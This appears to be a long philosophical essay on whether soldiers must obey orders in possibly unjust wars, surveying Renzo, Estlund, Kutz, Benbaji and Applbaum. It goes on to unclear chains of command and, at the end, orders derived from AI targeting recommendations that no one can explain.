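Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, agrees that soldiers can have a duty to fight in an unjust war, but he gives their own judgment a larger role. He starts from a test of authority proposed by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. As Kutz (2025) summarises it in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, an authority passes the test if people generally act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. An environmental regulator may pass this test for a factory owner who wants to avoid poisoning her neighbours, because it knows more about chemicals than she does and can make other factories follow the same rules. She would lose much of this benefit if she obeyed only the rules she had checked herself.

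Raz concludes that an order gives people a reason to do something and also an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Renzo's illustration, a man who craves a doughnut has a reason to eat it, but if he has promised his wife not to eat doughnuts, he also has a reason not to act on the craving. Similarly, an order excludes the considerations that the authority was supposed to have weighed already. The subordinate may think about them, but they must not affect what she does.

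Renzo thinks Raz's exclusionary account goes too far. Suppose a doctor, trying to help, tells a nurse to give a patient a pill, and the nurse has strong evidence that it will kill him. Because the doctor was supposed to consider the pill's effect on the patient, Raz's account requires the nurse to leave that effect out of his decision, which cannot be right. But a hospital would not work well either if nurses treated every instruction as mere advice. Raz allowed that some mistakes may disqualify an order, but Renzo does not think an exception for clear mistakes can fix the account.

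On Renzo's account, an order creates only a presumption that the subordinate should leave the excluded reasons out of her decision. The presumption lapses when she is justified in believing, and sufficiently confident, that the authority has made a mistake. She may then weigh the reasons for obeying against the reasons for refusing, and in an unjust war the reasons against killing innocent people will normally outweigh the reasons for obeying. Until then she must obey, even if the war is in fact unjust, and Renzo considers her justified in doing so, not just excused.

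How closely a soldier must examine an order depends on how likely the authority is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. A driver does not need to investigate whether a traffic light is necessary, because obeying an unnecessary one does little harm. But states often go to war for bad reasons, and many innocent people die when they do, so a soldier has a duty to look into the reasons for the war, and reading one official statement is not enough.

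Renzo does not say how confident the lieutenant must be that the war is unjust before she should refuse to fight. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and after a month of careful reading she is 70% sure. McMahan would tell her to refuse, while Renzo would tell her to fight. If she were 90% sure, Renzo would normally tell her to refuse too. Estlund might still tell her to fight, provided that her country had made an honest effort and its view of the facts was not too unreasonable.

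The presumption applies only to orders that a legitimate state gives in good faith. For Renzo, a legitimate state protects its members' basic rights and does not intentionally violate those of outsiders, but it need not be a democracy. Its authority comes from people's duty to spare one another the dangers of life without government, which they can do only by accepting a common authority. A soldier's duty to obey is pro tanto, meaning it is real but a weightier duty can override it. Unlike Ryan's version, it does not depend on whether her refusal would weaken the state. Similarly, people should usually keep a promise even though breaking one does not damage the institution of promising.

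Renzo compares his presumption to the presumption of innocence, which governs how a court treats a defendant rather than what it believes about him. But the presumption of innocence protects the person the court might harm, whereas Renzo's favours harming people in another country until the soldier is sure enough that it is wrong. The comparison explains how a presumption can guide action, but it does not show that this one should favour harming them.

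### Victims who owe the state nothing

In September 2025 the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published a symposium on Renzo's article, with comments by Thomas Christiano, Christopher Kutz and Estlund. In his reply, *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) distinguishes prisons from wars. An innocent man convicted by a fair court is subject to the same legal system as his jailer, so we might think he has a duty to accept the mistaken verdict and bear the harm it causes him. A foreign villager has no such duty towards a government that mistakenly attacks her country.

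How much this damages Estlund's argument depends on whether Jason's duty rests on the convict's duty. Elizabeth's case suggests that it need not, because it is hard to believe that an innocent man has a duty to let her kill him. Someone who thinks she should still throw the switch will not find the objection very serious. But someone who accepted Jason's case and hesitated over Elizabeth's now has another reason not to extend the argument to soldiers.

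Renzo's own view faces the same difficulty. In his earlier article, he argued that the Swedes benefit when Danes are bound by their state's good-faith decisions about war. Without such authority there would still be wars, he thought, but groups less concerned with justice would fight them. The Swedes do benefit if Danes may not attack them without a responsible state's decision, but it is much less clear that they benefit if Danes must attack whenever such a state orders it. Renzo does not claim that the order takes away the Swedes' rights. They may fight back, and he allows that the Danes may afterwards owe them compensation and an apology.

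Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, doubts that preventing private wars requires giving states the power to order unjust ones, since ordinary police might be enough to stop armed groups from fighting. He thinks Renzo should also consider a world in which states can oblige their citizens to fight, but only in justified wars.

Renzo answers that soldiers would then have to decide whether a war was justified before they knew whether they had to obey, which would defeat the purpose of having an authority. He compares orders to promises. Suppose you promise to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers, and neither of you knows that the switch will electrocute his neighbour. Renzo thinks the promise still creates a duty, though your duty not to harm the neighbour overrides it once you discover the danger. If such promises were binding only when harmless, nobody could rely on them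 without first checking for hidden dangers.

This argument is not entirely convincing, because an army would work in much the same way if soldiers only presumed that their orders were binding, even though orders to fight unjust wars are not. People rely on banknotes in this way, without testing each one, although forged notes are worthless. A soldier who obeyed a mistaken order would then have an excuse rather than a justification.

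In *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023) object that neither Estlund nor Renzo properly separates the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that do not. They also argue that both philosophers take right and wrong to depend on the facts rather than on people's evidence, which makes it hard to see how being unsure about the war could by itself justify a soldier in killing innocent people. Renzo replies that the order is itself one of the relevant facts. A judge who knows that a defendant is guilty must acquit him if the prosecution fails to prove it, because she has a duty to follow the procedure. Venezia had also objected that becoming confident of something cannot create a new duty. Renzo answers that confidence only allows the soldier to take account of her existing duty not to help kill innocent people.

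### Unjust states and divided democracies

Renzo holds that a seriously unjust state cannot create any duty to obey. Christiano questions whether legitimacy must be all or nothing. A state that persecutes some of its citizens might still be right to resist an invasion and might organize the defence well. If states have authority because they help people do what justice requires, such a state's military orders should bind even if its other orders do not.

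Renzo replies that it is unrealistic to separate war from the rest of government, because the taxes that pay for the army will also pay for the persecution. He thinks that even if war could be separated, injustice elsewhere would destroy the state's claim to obedience. A crime family that feeds the poor and keeps other criminals out of a city does not gain a right to command its residents, though they may sometimes have good reason to do what it asks. So a dictator's soldiers may be right to resist an invasion because resisting it is just, but not because the dictator has ordered it. That seems right about the dictator, but a battalion under attack still needs someone to coordinate it, and on Renzo's view its members have no duty to obey anyone.

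Christiano imagines a democracy debating whether to strike first at a potential enemy. The majority thinks a strike is justified if the enemy will probably attack, while the minority thinks an attack must be nearly certain. After a long and fair debate, both sides are confident and have good grounds for their views. Renzo's rule would apparently allow soldiers in the minority to refuse to fight. Christiano doubts that they may, because going against a fair majority decision fails to treat their fellow citizens as equals. But the people they would attack had no vote. He concludes that the soldiers face a moral dilemma between their duty to their fellow citizens and their duty to their victims.

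Kutz has almost the opposite worry, that hardly any soldier will ever be confident enough to refuse, because governments have an answer to every criticism and people continue to disagree about nearly all wars other than direct defence of the homeland. He thinks Renzo's soldiers would in practice fight whenever Walzer's would. Both worries are reasonable because Renzo has not specified how confident a soldier must be to refuse. If the threshold is low, large minorities could refuse to fight in any controversial war, and if it is high, his view differs little from the traditional one.

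### Jose and Hana

Kutz tests Renzo's view with an invented soldier called Jose, a volunteer from a reasonably just state. Jose knows that people disagree about the war, but he accepts his government's case. He follows the rules of war and kills enemy soldiers and some civilians. Years later, most jurists conclude that the war was illegal and unjust, and Jose agrees. If he was never confident enough to refuse, Renzo's view implies that he was justified.

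Kutz then asks what Jose could say to Hana, a villager who lost her husband or her house because of him. He could hardly tell her that he was justified and that she should complain to his president. According to Kutz, Jose had a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and neither overrode the other. His situation was tragic because he would have done wrong either way.

Renzo agrees that Jose should feel regret and may owe Hana an apology, but he does not think this shows that Jose faced a dilemma. In a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who kills someone through no fault of his own should also feel regret. Renzo's test for a real dilemma is whether each side would have a legitimate complaint if the person chose the other. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces against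 the Nazis. His mother could fairly complain if he joined up, and his fellow soldiers could fairly complain if he stayed with her. A neighbour could not fairly complain if the young man joined up instead of watering the neighbour's plants.

Renzo applies this test to a soldier who is confident enough to refuse. Her fellow citizens would have no legitimate complaint if she did, so she faces no dilemma. But Jose was not that confident. If he had refused, Renzo would presumably have to accept that Jose's fellow citizens could complain that he had failed in his duty. Renzo also accepts that Hana can complain that Jose wronged her by fighting. By this test, Jose seems to have faced a dilemma, unless Renzo can show that Hana's complaint is not about Jose's choice.

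Kutz thinks Renzo's model works much better for orders about how to fight, because the rules are clearer and soldiers learn them in training. He contrasts an order to shell a working hospital, which a soldier must refuse, with an order to shell a building that was once known to be a hospital and reportedly now holds weapons too. The soldier should obey the second order if military lawyers have approved the attack and she sees nothing to contradict the intelligence. If the lieutenant has watched children go into the building at the edge of the town, she has evidence that could defeat the presumption.

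### How much an order can weigh

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, defends much of Renzo's position but thinks it gives too little weight to how terrible an order might be. Suppose a soldier would contribute to the collapse of civilization by obeying. He has good reason to believe this but is slightly less confident than Renzo requires. Renzo's rule seems to require him to obey, which Estlund finds unacceptable. A critic can ask why killing innocent people should not be another exception.

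Renzo points out that a war might also be necessary to prevent the collapse of civilization. If a soldier's doubts were enough to cancel an order, a state could not rely on its army in such a war. This is a good reason not to let every serious doubt cancel an order, but it does not show that soldiers must always be equally confident before they refuse. Renzo already asks soldiers to investigate more carefully when more is at stake. He could also let them refuse with less confidence when obeying might do enormous harm and refusing would probably do little.

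Estlund also disputes Renzo's claim that a soldier can wrong her victim while acting permissibly. He would say that the soldier's duty not to kill was only apparent, and that the people who gave the order wronged the victim. Renzo replies that the soldier would then have had no reason not to kill, so Jose would have nothing to regret.

The more ambitious part of Estlund's argument concerns national defence. He challenges the common view that only preventing death or injury, or the victim's own guilt, could justify killing someone. He imagines a country called Crushia, which forces most of its soldiers to invade its neighbour Nukraine, with figures loosely based on reports from the war in Ukraine. At least a million Crushian soldiers take part, and they kill or seriously injure about 450,000 people, an average of at most 0.45 victims per soldier over the whole war. If some soldiers harm several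 people, more than half harm nobody. Each soldier is an immediate threat only a small part of the time. Estlund also assumes that Crushia would not kill large numbers of people if Nukraine held back.

If only death, injury or guilt could justify killing, Nukraine would effectively have to surrender. Most people would reject that, so they must think protecting a country's independence can also justify killing. Estlund adds that a private citizen may have no right to kill Crushian soldiers for this purpose, but a soldier under orders may have that right. If so, an order can make an otherwise wrongful killing permissible, perhaps even when the commanders are mistaken about the need for war.

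Renzo rejects the last part of this argument. In many countries a person must be 18 to drink alcohol legally, but being 18 is not a reason to drink. Likewise, soldiers may need an order before they can defend their country, but the people's interest in governing themselves is what justifies the killing. Disobeying an order does not in itself harm anyone, so the value of obedience cannot outweigh innocent lives. Renzo thinks an order can bind only because it keeps some reasons out of the soldier's decision until she is confident enough.

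Renzo's reply weakens the argument from national defence, but it makes his own position harder to explain to the victims. He agrees that obedience is worth less than their lives, yet he would have an uncertain soldier obey without comparing the two. Estlund thinks that both sides rely on intuitions the other does not share, and he claims only that the case against obedience is not obvious. He also limits the dispute to cases where, among other things, the commanders have done all that anyone could expect to avoid an unjust war and know everything relevant that the soldier knows. This excludes a soldier who has important information that her commanders lack.

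### Conditions for a binding order

| View | Who gives the order | How the state decided on war | When the duty to obey gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estlund | A commander whose legitimate authority is assumed, serving a state that is democratic in the right ways | An honest mistake, by a process that tends to go to war only when war is just | The order is not even close to just, or its factual basis is not even close to reasonable |
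| Renzo | A legitimate state, which need not be a democracy; the order is assumed to come from it | In good faith | The soldier is justified in believing that the order is seriously unjust and is confident enough of it |
| Christiano | A democratic state | By a fair majority decision that treats citizens as equals | The duty remains, but it may conflict with the duty to the victims without either clearly winning |

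## Whether a chosen limit on responsibility survives an unclear chain of command

Estlund and Renzo assume that a soldier's orders come from someone with the right to give them. The lieutenant cannot be sure of that, because she has never met the man on the radio. But her doubt matters only if soldiers can sometimes leave responsibility for a war's ends to other people. If they never can, she would be just as responsible under a captain she had known for years.

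### What an oath can do

One argument is that the lieutenant promised to obey. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Promises and Following Orders* (2013), a post on a blog by political philosophers, grants that a promise can give people a duty to obey the law even if governments have no authority of their own. But if you promise to obey Bob and he tells you to murder John, you have no duty to do it. The same blog's *Rights Theory* explains why. Before any promise, some acts are forbidden, some are required and the rest are optional. A promise can make an optional act required or forbidden, but it cannot lift a prohibition, because the victim still has his rights.

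Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* adds that a promise cannot lend moral support to killing, because otherwise anyone who wanted to kill a person could gain that support by promising a friend to do it. Recruits also cannot foresee what their superiors will order, so even a sincere promise to obey is too poorly informed to bind them to every later order.

An oath still matters in many cases. If the lieutenant could take her platoon by either of two roads, her oath commits her to the one the captain orders, and much of military life consists of orders like that. But she can't use her oath to work out whether firing on the building is forbidden.

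An oath can even add to a person's responsibility. The 2013 post compares Bob, who locks cannabis users in his basement, with Charlie, a police officer who jails them because the law requires it. Assuming the law is unjust, the post judges Charlie more harshly because he swore to protect people and betrayed them. That seems too harsh on a soldier who honestly misjudges a war, but it is a fair warning to anyone who thinks an oath only protects them from blame.

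### Professional roles

A more ambitious argument appeals to the soldier's role. Soldiers, lawyers and officials often claim that their jobs permit them to harm people in ways that would be wrong in private life. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, tests this claim with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison each other for their own gain. In Roland, they do the same things, but always as trustees for someone else. The people of Roland are proud of their devotion to duty, although their victims are no better off. Applbaum asks how someone can be obliged to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for himself, and calls this the problem of hired hands.

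Applbaum rejects the idea that harm done in a role can be attributed to the role instead of the person, because the ordinary description of an act still applies when someone performs it in a role. A lawyer who engages in zealous advocacy may still be lying, and presumably a soldier who engages a target is still killing someone. He also argues that a good institution may allow things that the people in it should not do. A country may therefore be right to have an army that demands obedience, even though its soldiers may be wrong to obey a particular order.

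Applbaum concludes that roles "ordinarily" cannot create moral permissions. He finds the most promising exception in an argument from fair play: people who willingly benefit from a system of rules may have to put up with what the rules allow others to do to them. He thinks few adversarial professions meet the argument's conditions.

Benbaji (2011), in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, argues that soldiers do meet them. A promise to kill is troubling because the victim never agreed to it, so Benbaji brings the victims into the agreement. On his account, everyone who joins an army accepts the same role, and the rules of that role allow enemy soldiers to kill them in battle, whichever side is just. If these rules are fair, and leave decent states and their people better off than the alternatives would, soldiers who enlist give up their right not to be killed by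 enemy soldiers in an unjust war. Benbaji does not defend the claim that the rules are fair.

Few recruits know that they are agreeing to this. Benbaji compares them to a couple who marry without knowing the law on divorce but are still bound by it. The comparison is not very reassuring, since a soldier killed in an unjust attack has no way out like the divorce often open to a spouse who misunderstood the terms. He argues that conscripts also accept the role, in the sense that they decided to serve rather than face punishment, though he recognises that consent under threat may be too weak to waive a right. He leaves out civilians for lack of space, so Jose cannot use the argument to answer Hana until someone extends it to them.

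McMahan answers with another duel. A good man agrees to fight only because refusing would look like admitting that a villain's accusations are true, and the villain kills him. The man's consent did not give the villain a right to kill him. Benbaji answers more cautiously that soldiers can give up their right not to be killed only because, under the rules they all accept, states take on the responsibility for war, whereas nobody takes on the villain's responsibility in the duel.

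### Transferring responsibility and cancelling it

In the cautious version of Benbaji's view, an unjust attack still violates the rights of the soldiers it kills. The attacking state, rather than its soldiers, violates those rights, because responsibility for the war has passed from the soldiers to the state. The state must therefore answer for every unjust death. If responsibility were cancelled instead of transferred, the victims' families would have no one to accuse.

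People can transfer responsibility only to someone who accepts it. Parents can go out for the evening if a babysitter has agreed to look after their child, but if they leave her with a neighbour who never agreed, they are still responsible for her. If a friend wrongly assured them that the neighbour had agreed, they may have an excuse, but nobody was looking after the child. Similarly, Benbaji thinks soldiers can pass on responsibility only if states undertake to make sure that their wars are just.

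The comparison is too favorable to the soldier, because the parents hand over the whole task while she still does the killing herself. McMahan therefore denies that any convention can free people from responsibility for those they intentionally kill. Benbaji replies that responsibility is largely a matter of convention. He compares a man who carelessly pushes someone into the path of a car with a man who carelessly fails to pull someone back. They are equally negligent, yet most people hold the first more responsible for the death. Benbaji concludes that responsibility depends on more than people's states of mind, so society may be able to assign it to an institution. But the example seems to support McMahan's view at least as much, since a soldier who fires is more like the man who pushes.

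The state's responsibility can also increase without reducing the soldier's. A person who hires a killer can be fully responsible for the murder without making the killer any less responsible. Imiola takes a similar view of soldiers in the Boston Review, where he argues that their contract with the state does not remove their duty to examine its wars. Benbaji has shown at most that soldiers can transfer responsibility to a decent state that has accepted it, so it matters what happens when the state changes or when nobody can tell who speaks for it.

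### The executioner who outlasted his masters

Charles-Henri Sanson, the Paris executioner whose defence Estlund rejected, is a hard test for the idea that a role can limit responsibility. According to The Paris Review's *The Bloody Family History of the Guillotine*, he took over his sick father's work at 15 and formally succeeded him in 1778. In January 1793 he executed Louis XVI, whom he had served. During the Terror, his superiors ordered him to execute more than 2,000 people in twelve months, including the revolutionary leader Georges Danton. He handed the job to his son in 1795. His grandson later published anguished extracts from what he said were Sanson's diaries, but no diaries survive, so nobody knows what Sanson privately thought.

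Applbaum's *Professional Detachment* (1995) constructs the best defence the executioner Sanson could have given in a debate with his critic, the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, *Session 26* (2012), set out the exchange. Sanson argues that an executioner must put aside his own opinion of a sentence. If he carried out only the sentences he agreed with, he would be killing people because he personally condemned them, which would make him a kind of assassin. Only Sanson could *execute* Robespierre, though any number of vengeful citizens could have killed him.

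Mercier replies that he is asking Sanson only to refuse some of the killings the courts order, not to kill anyone they have spared. This seems right, because an executioner who refuses to behead people he knows to be innocent still needs a court's sentence before he beheads anyone else. His personal opinion has therefore not replaced the law.

Mercier also complains that Sanson would kill for any boss. Sanson denies it. He says he serves social order, which depends on the state's monopoly on violence, and that he would resign if the state became so unstable that obeying it no longer preserved order. He judges the role as a whole rather than each execution.

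This is a considerable concession, because Sanson can no longer leave everything above him to other people. He has to judge whether there is still a state worth serving. He may never have applied this test, since he often executed people from whom he had recently taken orders. He may have believed that Paris was safer with an official executioner than with lynch mobs. But keeping order does not give a regime the right to condemn people, any more than it gives that right to a gang that keeps a neighbourhood quiet.

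Benbaji also compares soldiers to executioners. He thinks an executioner in a fair system may carry out a mistaken sentence, although it might be honourable to refuse or resign, whereas Sanson thinks an executioner must carry it out in any system. Applbaum himself concludes that officials have to judge whether both their role and its demands are legitimate. He argues that roles have no moral content of their own and that some can be performed well only by behaving badly.

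Sanson's job changed little when the monarchy fell, except for the guillotine and the number of victims. But even if Louis XVI had accepted responsibility for the executions carried out in his name, he could not have accepted it for those that Robespierre wanted. A soldier can likewise keep her role after a change of government, but the limit on her responsibility lapses unless the new government has the standing to take on that responsibility.

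### Two officers, or two governments

The lieutenant's chain of command could be unclear in at least five ways:

- Two superiors in the same army both claim to command her.
- Two governments both claim the army.
- The order is genuine, but she cannot question whoever issued it.
- She knows who her superior is, but not whether he has the legal power to order this.
- The wording of the order is ambiguous.

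In each case, responsibility for the ends could stay with her superiors or return to her. If it returns to her, she may still have an excuse because she reasonably believed it had stayed with them.

Suppose her previous company commander radios her to hold her fire. Both officers serve the same government, and neither disputes its aims in the war. If she could leave those aims to the government before, she still can. But she has to decide which officer to obey, and she is responsible for how she decides. She should try to reach someone senior to both. If nobody replies and her platoon can take cover, it would be reasonable to wait, because she can still fire ten minutes later but cannot take back a shell she has fired.

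The confusion may extend to the government. Applbaum (2019), in *Legitimacy*, holds that a government's actions must reflect its decisions and its decisions must reflect its reasons, and that a government unable to govern itself has no right to govern others. He is writing about dangers to established democracies. Still, if the president had ordered the army home and the defence minister had ordered it to advance, the lieutenant would have no settled decision about the war to defer to. She would again be responsible for the ends unless she could tell which of the two had the right to decide.

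Rival governments pose a harder problem, because there is nobody above them to ask, and asking either one assumes that it has the right to answer. English writers often settled such disputes by asking who was actually in power. Thomas Hobbes (1651), writing just after the English civil wars, argues in *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last part of *Leviathan*, that an ordinary subject may submit to a conqueror once his livelihood lies behind the conqueror's lines. A soldier has taken on a further obligation, and may not change sides as long as the old power "keeps the field" and provides for him. After that, he may look for protection wherever he hopes to find it. Hobbes thinks that obedience is owed in return for protection, however a government came to power, since hardly any state could justify its own beginnings.

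Parliament had earlier protected soldiers whose king lost. Under *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*, which it passed ten years after Henry VII won the crown in battle, nobody could lose life or property for fighting for the king "for the time being", whatever the outcome. The Act did not protect anyone who later abandoned that allegiance. According to *Allegiance and The Usurper* (1967), the jurist Edward Coke held that people could commit treason only against the king in possession of the crown, and most later writers agreed. William Blackstone had doubts, and thought the law excused people for obeying a king without a rightful claim but did not require them to oppose the rightful king.

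Blackstone distinguishes an excuse for serving whoever is in power from a duty to serve him, and the excuse is much weaker. These treason rules protect a soldier from punishment by the next king, but they don't cover the people she kills, so they don't show that the king she served took over her responsibility for those deaths.

Possession of power is a poor guide to allegiance when nobody clearly has it. A treatise on treason excerpted in *Article 3, Section 3, Clauses 1 and 2* assigns allegiance to whoever is in "full and actual exercise" of royal power. Algernon Sidney, in *Section 35* of his *Discourses Concerning Government*, insists that the people must also have received that person as king. Perkin Warbeck and Lambert Simnel claimed Henry VII's throne, but their claims did not make them even de facto kings.

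If two governments each held half the country and paid half the army, Hobbes would have each soldier stay with the side that fed him. That might prevent some chaos, but being fed by a government is not a reason to think it is morally permitted to send you to kill. The lieutenant would have to decide which government to serve, and she would be responsible for that decision. If she chose carefully but wrongly, she might have an excuse. Once she had chosen, she might again leave the war's ends to her government, but on Benbaji's account only if it was a decent state that had accepted the duty to avoid unjust wars.

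### Silence, doubtful powers and vague words

In another version of the case, the captain proves that the order is genuine but says it came from higher up and he cannot discuss it. Armies often have good reasons for secrecy. Someone with authority has made the decision, so responsibility for the ends can remain with that person. The lieutenant can also still look into the reasons for the war, as Renzo requires. But she loses a chance to find out why her superiors chose this building. She must therefore rely more on what she can see when judging the choice of means, and if she sees children go in, nobody has given her a reason to ignore them. Even Sanson, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, clarified his instructions with his superiors.

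It matters whether anyone else can question the source of the order. If a court or parliament can later demand an explanation, secrecy has only delayed accountability. If nobody ever can, responsibility has in practice disappeared rather than passed to someone else, and the lieutenant would have little reason to think that anyone had accepted it.

A superior who has the right to command her may still lack the power to give a particular order. For example, the building might stand just across a border when parliament has authorised fighting only on the near side. Courts may never settle the matter. The legal website Just Security notes that no US federal court has ever found an American armed conflict unlawful, and concludes that soldiers have no legal duty to disobey orders to deploy to a conflict of questionable legality. But the fact that no court has ruled against a deployment does not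 mean that it was within the president's powers, much less that taking part was right.

Applbaum discusses a civilian dispute of this kind. President Nixon wanted to remove Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking the Watergate tapes. Some officials refused to dismiss Cox, and others brought about his dismissal. Applbaum concludes that, on plausible assumptions, obeying the president violated political liberties and was not permissible, even though both groups might seem to have acted rightly by playing their parts in a system of divided powers. Officials who consider disobeying must ask, among other things, whether the order falls within the legitimate jurisdiction of the person who gave it.

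If the captain has no power to order an attack across the border, the lieutenant cannot rely on his office to limit her responsibility. The captain is responsible for ordering the attack, but nobody entitled to extend the war has decided to do so, so the lieutenant is again responsible for taking part in extending it. She is excused if she reasonably believed that he had the power. This rule is stricter than Estlund's view that mildly unjust orders can still bind. One could allow a similar margin for officers who overstep their powers slightly and in good faith, and armies would probably be unworkable without one, but attacking another country is too serious an overstep to qualify.

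Finally, the captain might tell the soldier to "clear the building" just before the radio cuts out. He could mean that she should search it or destroy it. Her government is still responsible for the war, but she is responsible for the interpretation she acts on, and he shares the blame if he was careless or deliberately vague. If she cannot reach him, the possibility that he meant the more violent reading is a weak excuse for choosing it. Some vague orders also leave the goal open. An officer told only to "restore order" in a divided town may have to decide which side's order to restore, a political decision that her superiors have left to her.

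### Whether a soldier must keep checking

Sanson would say that a soldier should judge her role when she takes it up and then perform it. Otherwise she is always acting on her own opinion, and the role no longer guides what she does. Kutz favours some checking but gives a more practical reason for restraint. Small states depend on allies to deter larger neighbours, and an alliance is worth less if each allied soldier first considers for herself whether the conflict is just. Feser adds that most soldiers do not know the details of just war doctrine.

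Feser's point is about the justice of a war, and it is much weaker as an argument against checking who is in command. The lieutenant does not need training in theology to ask for a password or ask headquarters who commands her company. She may be better placed to answer these questions than anyone in the capital.

The main argument for continued checking is that the limit on a soldier's responsibility depends on conditions that can change. Estlund thinks declarations of war have often failed to meet his conditions. Benbaji's transfer requires a decent state that has accepted the duty to check its wars. A soldier who verified these conditions when she enlisted knows little about whether they still hold after a coup. The people she might kill also have no reason to accept her convenience as an excuse for not checking again.

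Benbaji questions where a duty to check would end. If an executioner who knows a prisoner is innocent must not kill him, Benbaji suggests, then an executioner who does not know must first make sure that the prisoner deserves to die. Every executioner would then have to retry every case, and soldiers would be in much the same position. One response, which Benbaji is inclined to accept, is to allow both executioners to kill the prisoner. Another is to deny that uncertainty always requires a full investigation. For example, people who would never knowingly buy stolen goods do not investigate every shop.

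Kutz compares Renzo's version of authority to the way sensible people use Wikipedia: they generally rely on it but check elsewhere before publishing something or making a large bet. This suggests that the lieutenant need not authenticate every message about rations, but should check when something has changed or when a mistake could kill people. The captain is new that morning, the radio is failing and the order is to fire on a building, so the lieutenant has ample reason to check.

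How well she checked also affects whether her belief excuses her. According to Kutz, American prosecutors judge a police officer who has used deadly force by establishing as many facts as they can and asking whether a reasonable officer could have made the same mistakes. A similar standard for soldiers would excuse the lieutenant for mistaking a stranger for her captain if he gave the right password and nothing else seemed wrong, but not just because her belief was sincere.

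### An illustration with three links

Small doubts about each link in a chain of command add up, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose the order is valid only if three things are true: the voice on the radio is the captain's, headquarters gave him command of the company, and headquarters answers to the lawful government. If the lieutenant is 95% confident of each link, her confidence in the whole chain is about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If she is 80% confident of each, it is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so she could be fairly sure of every link and still be only about half sure that the order is valid.

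Multiplying the figures assumes that the links are independent, so that learning that one holds would not change her confidence in the others. This may be false, because rebels who had seized headquarters could also have appointed a false captain. For the strong chain, the assumption matters little. Her confidence would be 95%, the same as for a single link, if the three links always held or failed together, and 85% if no two ever failed together. For the weak chain, it matters a great deal, because the same two cases give 80% and 40%.

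How confident a soldier must be that an order is valid before she obeys it depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the order is valid, *G* the harm she prevents by obeying a valid order, and *H* the harm she does by obeying an invalid one. If only these harms counted, she should obey when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*).

| Order | *H* compared with *G* | Confidence needed | Strong chain (86%) | Weak chain (51%) |
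|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard a crossroads overnight | One tenth | 9% | Enough | Enough |
| Fire on a building that seems to hold only gunmen | 3 times | 75% | Enough | Not enough |
| Fire on a building that children have entered | 19 times | 95% | Not enough | Not enough |

A call to headquarters might raise her confidence in each of the first two links of the weak chain from 80% to 99%. Her confidence in the whole chain would then be about 78%, just enough for the second order. More calls could not raise it above 80%, because headquarters cannot reliably vouch for its own legitimacy. For that she would need evidence from another source, such as a different unit or a broadcast from parliament.

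The formula leaves out several things. Waiting for confirmation has its own drawbacks, which could be serious if her platoon is under fire. McMahan would again give extra weight to *H*, and someone who values obedience for its own sake would add something to *G*. The formula also considers only whether the order is valid. If the attack would kill far too many children, even complete confidence in the captain's authority would not justify obeying.

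## Arguments over obeying AI commands that the operator does not understand

Suppose that the chain of command is now perfectly clear. The radio works, the man speaking is the captain, and he has every right to command the platoon. But the building first appeared on a list that decision-support software had produced, and the captain gives no reason for attacking it. His silence could have at least three explanations:

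- He is giving a secret order. He knows why the building is a target but may not tell her.
- He is passing on a recommendation that he understands. The software matched drone footage with radio signals from the roof, and he has checked both and agrees.
- He is passing on a recommendation that nobody can explain. The software ranked the building highly, and neither he nor anyone above him can say why.

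A lieutenant in the field cannot tell whether his captain understands the AI recommendation behind an order. If the captain does understand it, the order is much like an ordinary secret order. The captain has reasons of his own, and it matters little whether they came from software or an informant. If nobody can explain the recommendation, the captain has no such reasons to keep secret, and a court that questioned him would learn only that he had followed the recommendation.

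Detailed logs might help the court less than expected. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published in May 2026, Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log might show which data the software used without showing that anyone judged the attack justified.

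The captain may still have a general reason to trust the list, such as knowing that the software has been right 95 times out of 100 in similar towns. His order then resembles one based on a tip from an informant who is usually right but whom nobody can question. Armies act on such tips, so the lack of an explanation does not by itself show that the lieutenant should refuse. But the case for obeying depends on the software's record, because nobody understands why it chose this building.

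### A choice of means that the soldier cannot check

Software that selects targets takes over part of the choice of means, which the traditional division leaves to the soldier. The lieutenant is still formally responsible for that choice, but she may lack the knowledge to make it well.

Devitt (2022), in a chapter on civilian deaths caused by teams of people and AI, accepts the traditional division and argues that a person is blameworthy only if she understands the situation, can intervene, and controls her own decision. People with poor information are not blameworthy unless they kept themselves from being properly informed. The lieutenant can intervene by refusing to fire, but if nobody can tell her why the building is a target, she does not fully understand the situation.

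Not understanding the command does not automatically excuse the lieutenant, because she knows she does not understand it. We can blame a driver for driving fast in thick fog even though he cannot see what is ahead. Devitt similarly counts it as reckless to foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it. The lieutenant is therefore responsible for deciding to rely on the software, though she may not be responsible for its mistake. Whether her decision was reasonable depends on what she knew about the software's record, what she could see for herself, and how much time she had.

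### Teams under the direction of software

Military writers usually describe people working with machines as a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse, with AI directing teams of people, because AI has advanced faster at mental tasks than robots have at physical ones, such as crossing mud or loading a gun. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where workers follow software instructions on what to collect and where to find it. In an artillery unit of this kind, soldiers would haul and load the guns while software chose the targets.

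Sparrow and Henschke think that AI will begin as an adviser, but they predict that its advice will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders", even if nobody puts the software in command. Soldiers tend to trust a system that has usually been right, and it may use drone and satellite data that they cannot see. A soldier who follows her own judgement instead may then endanger the people around her.

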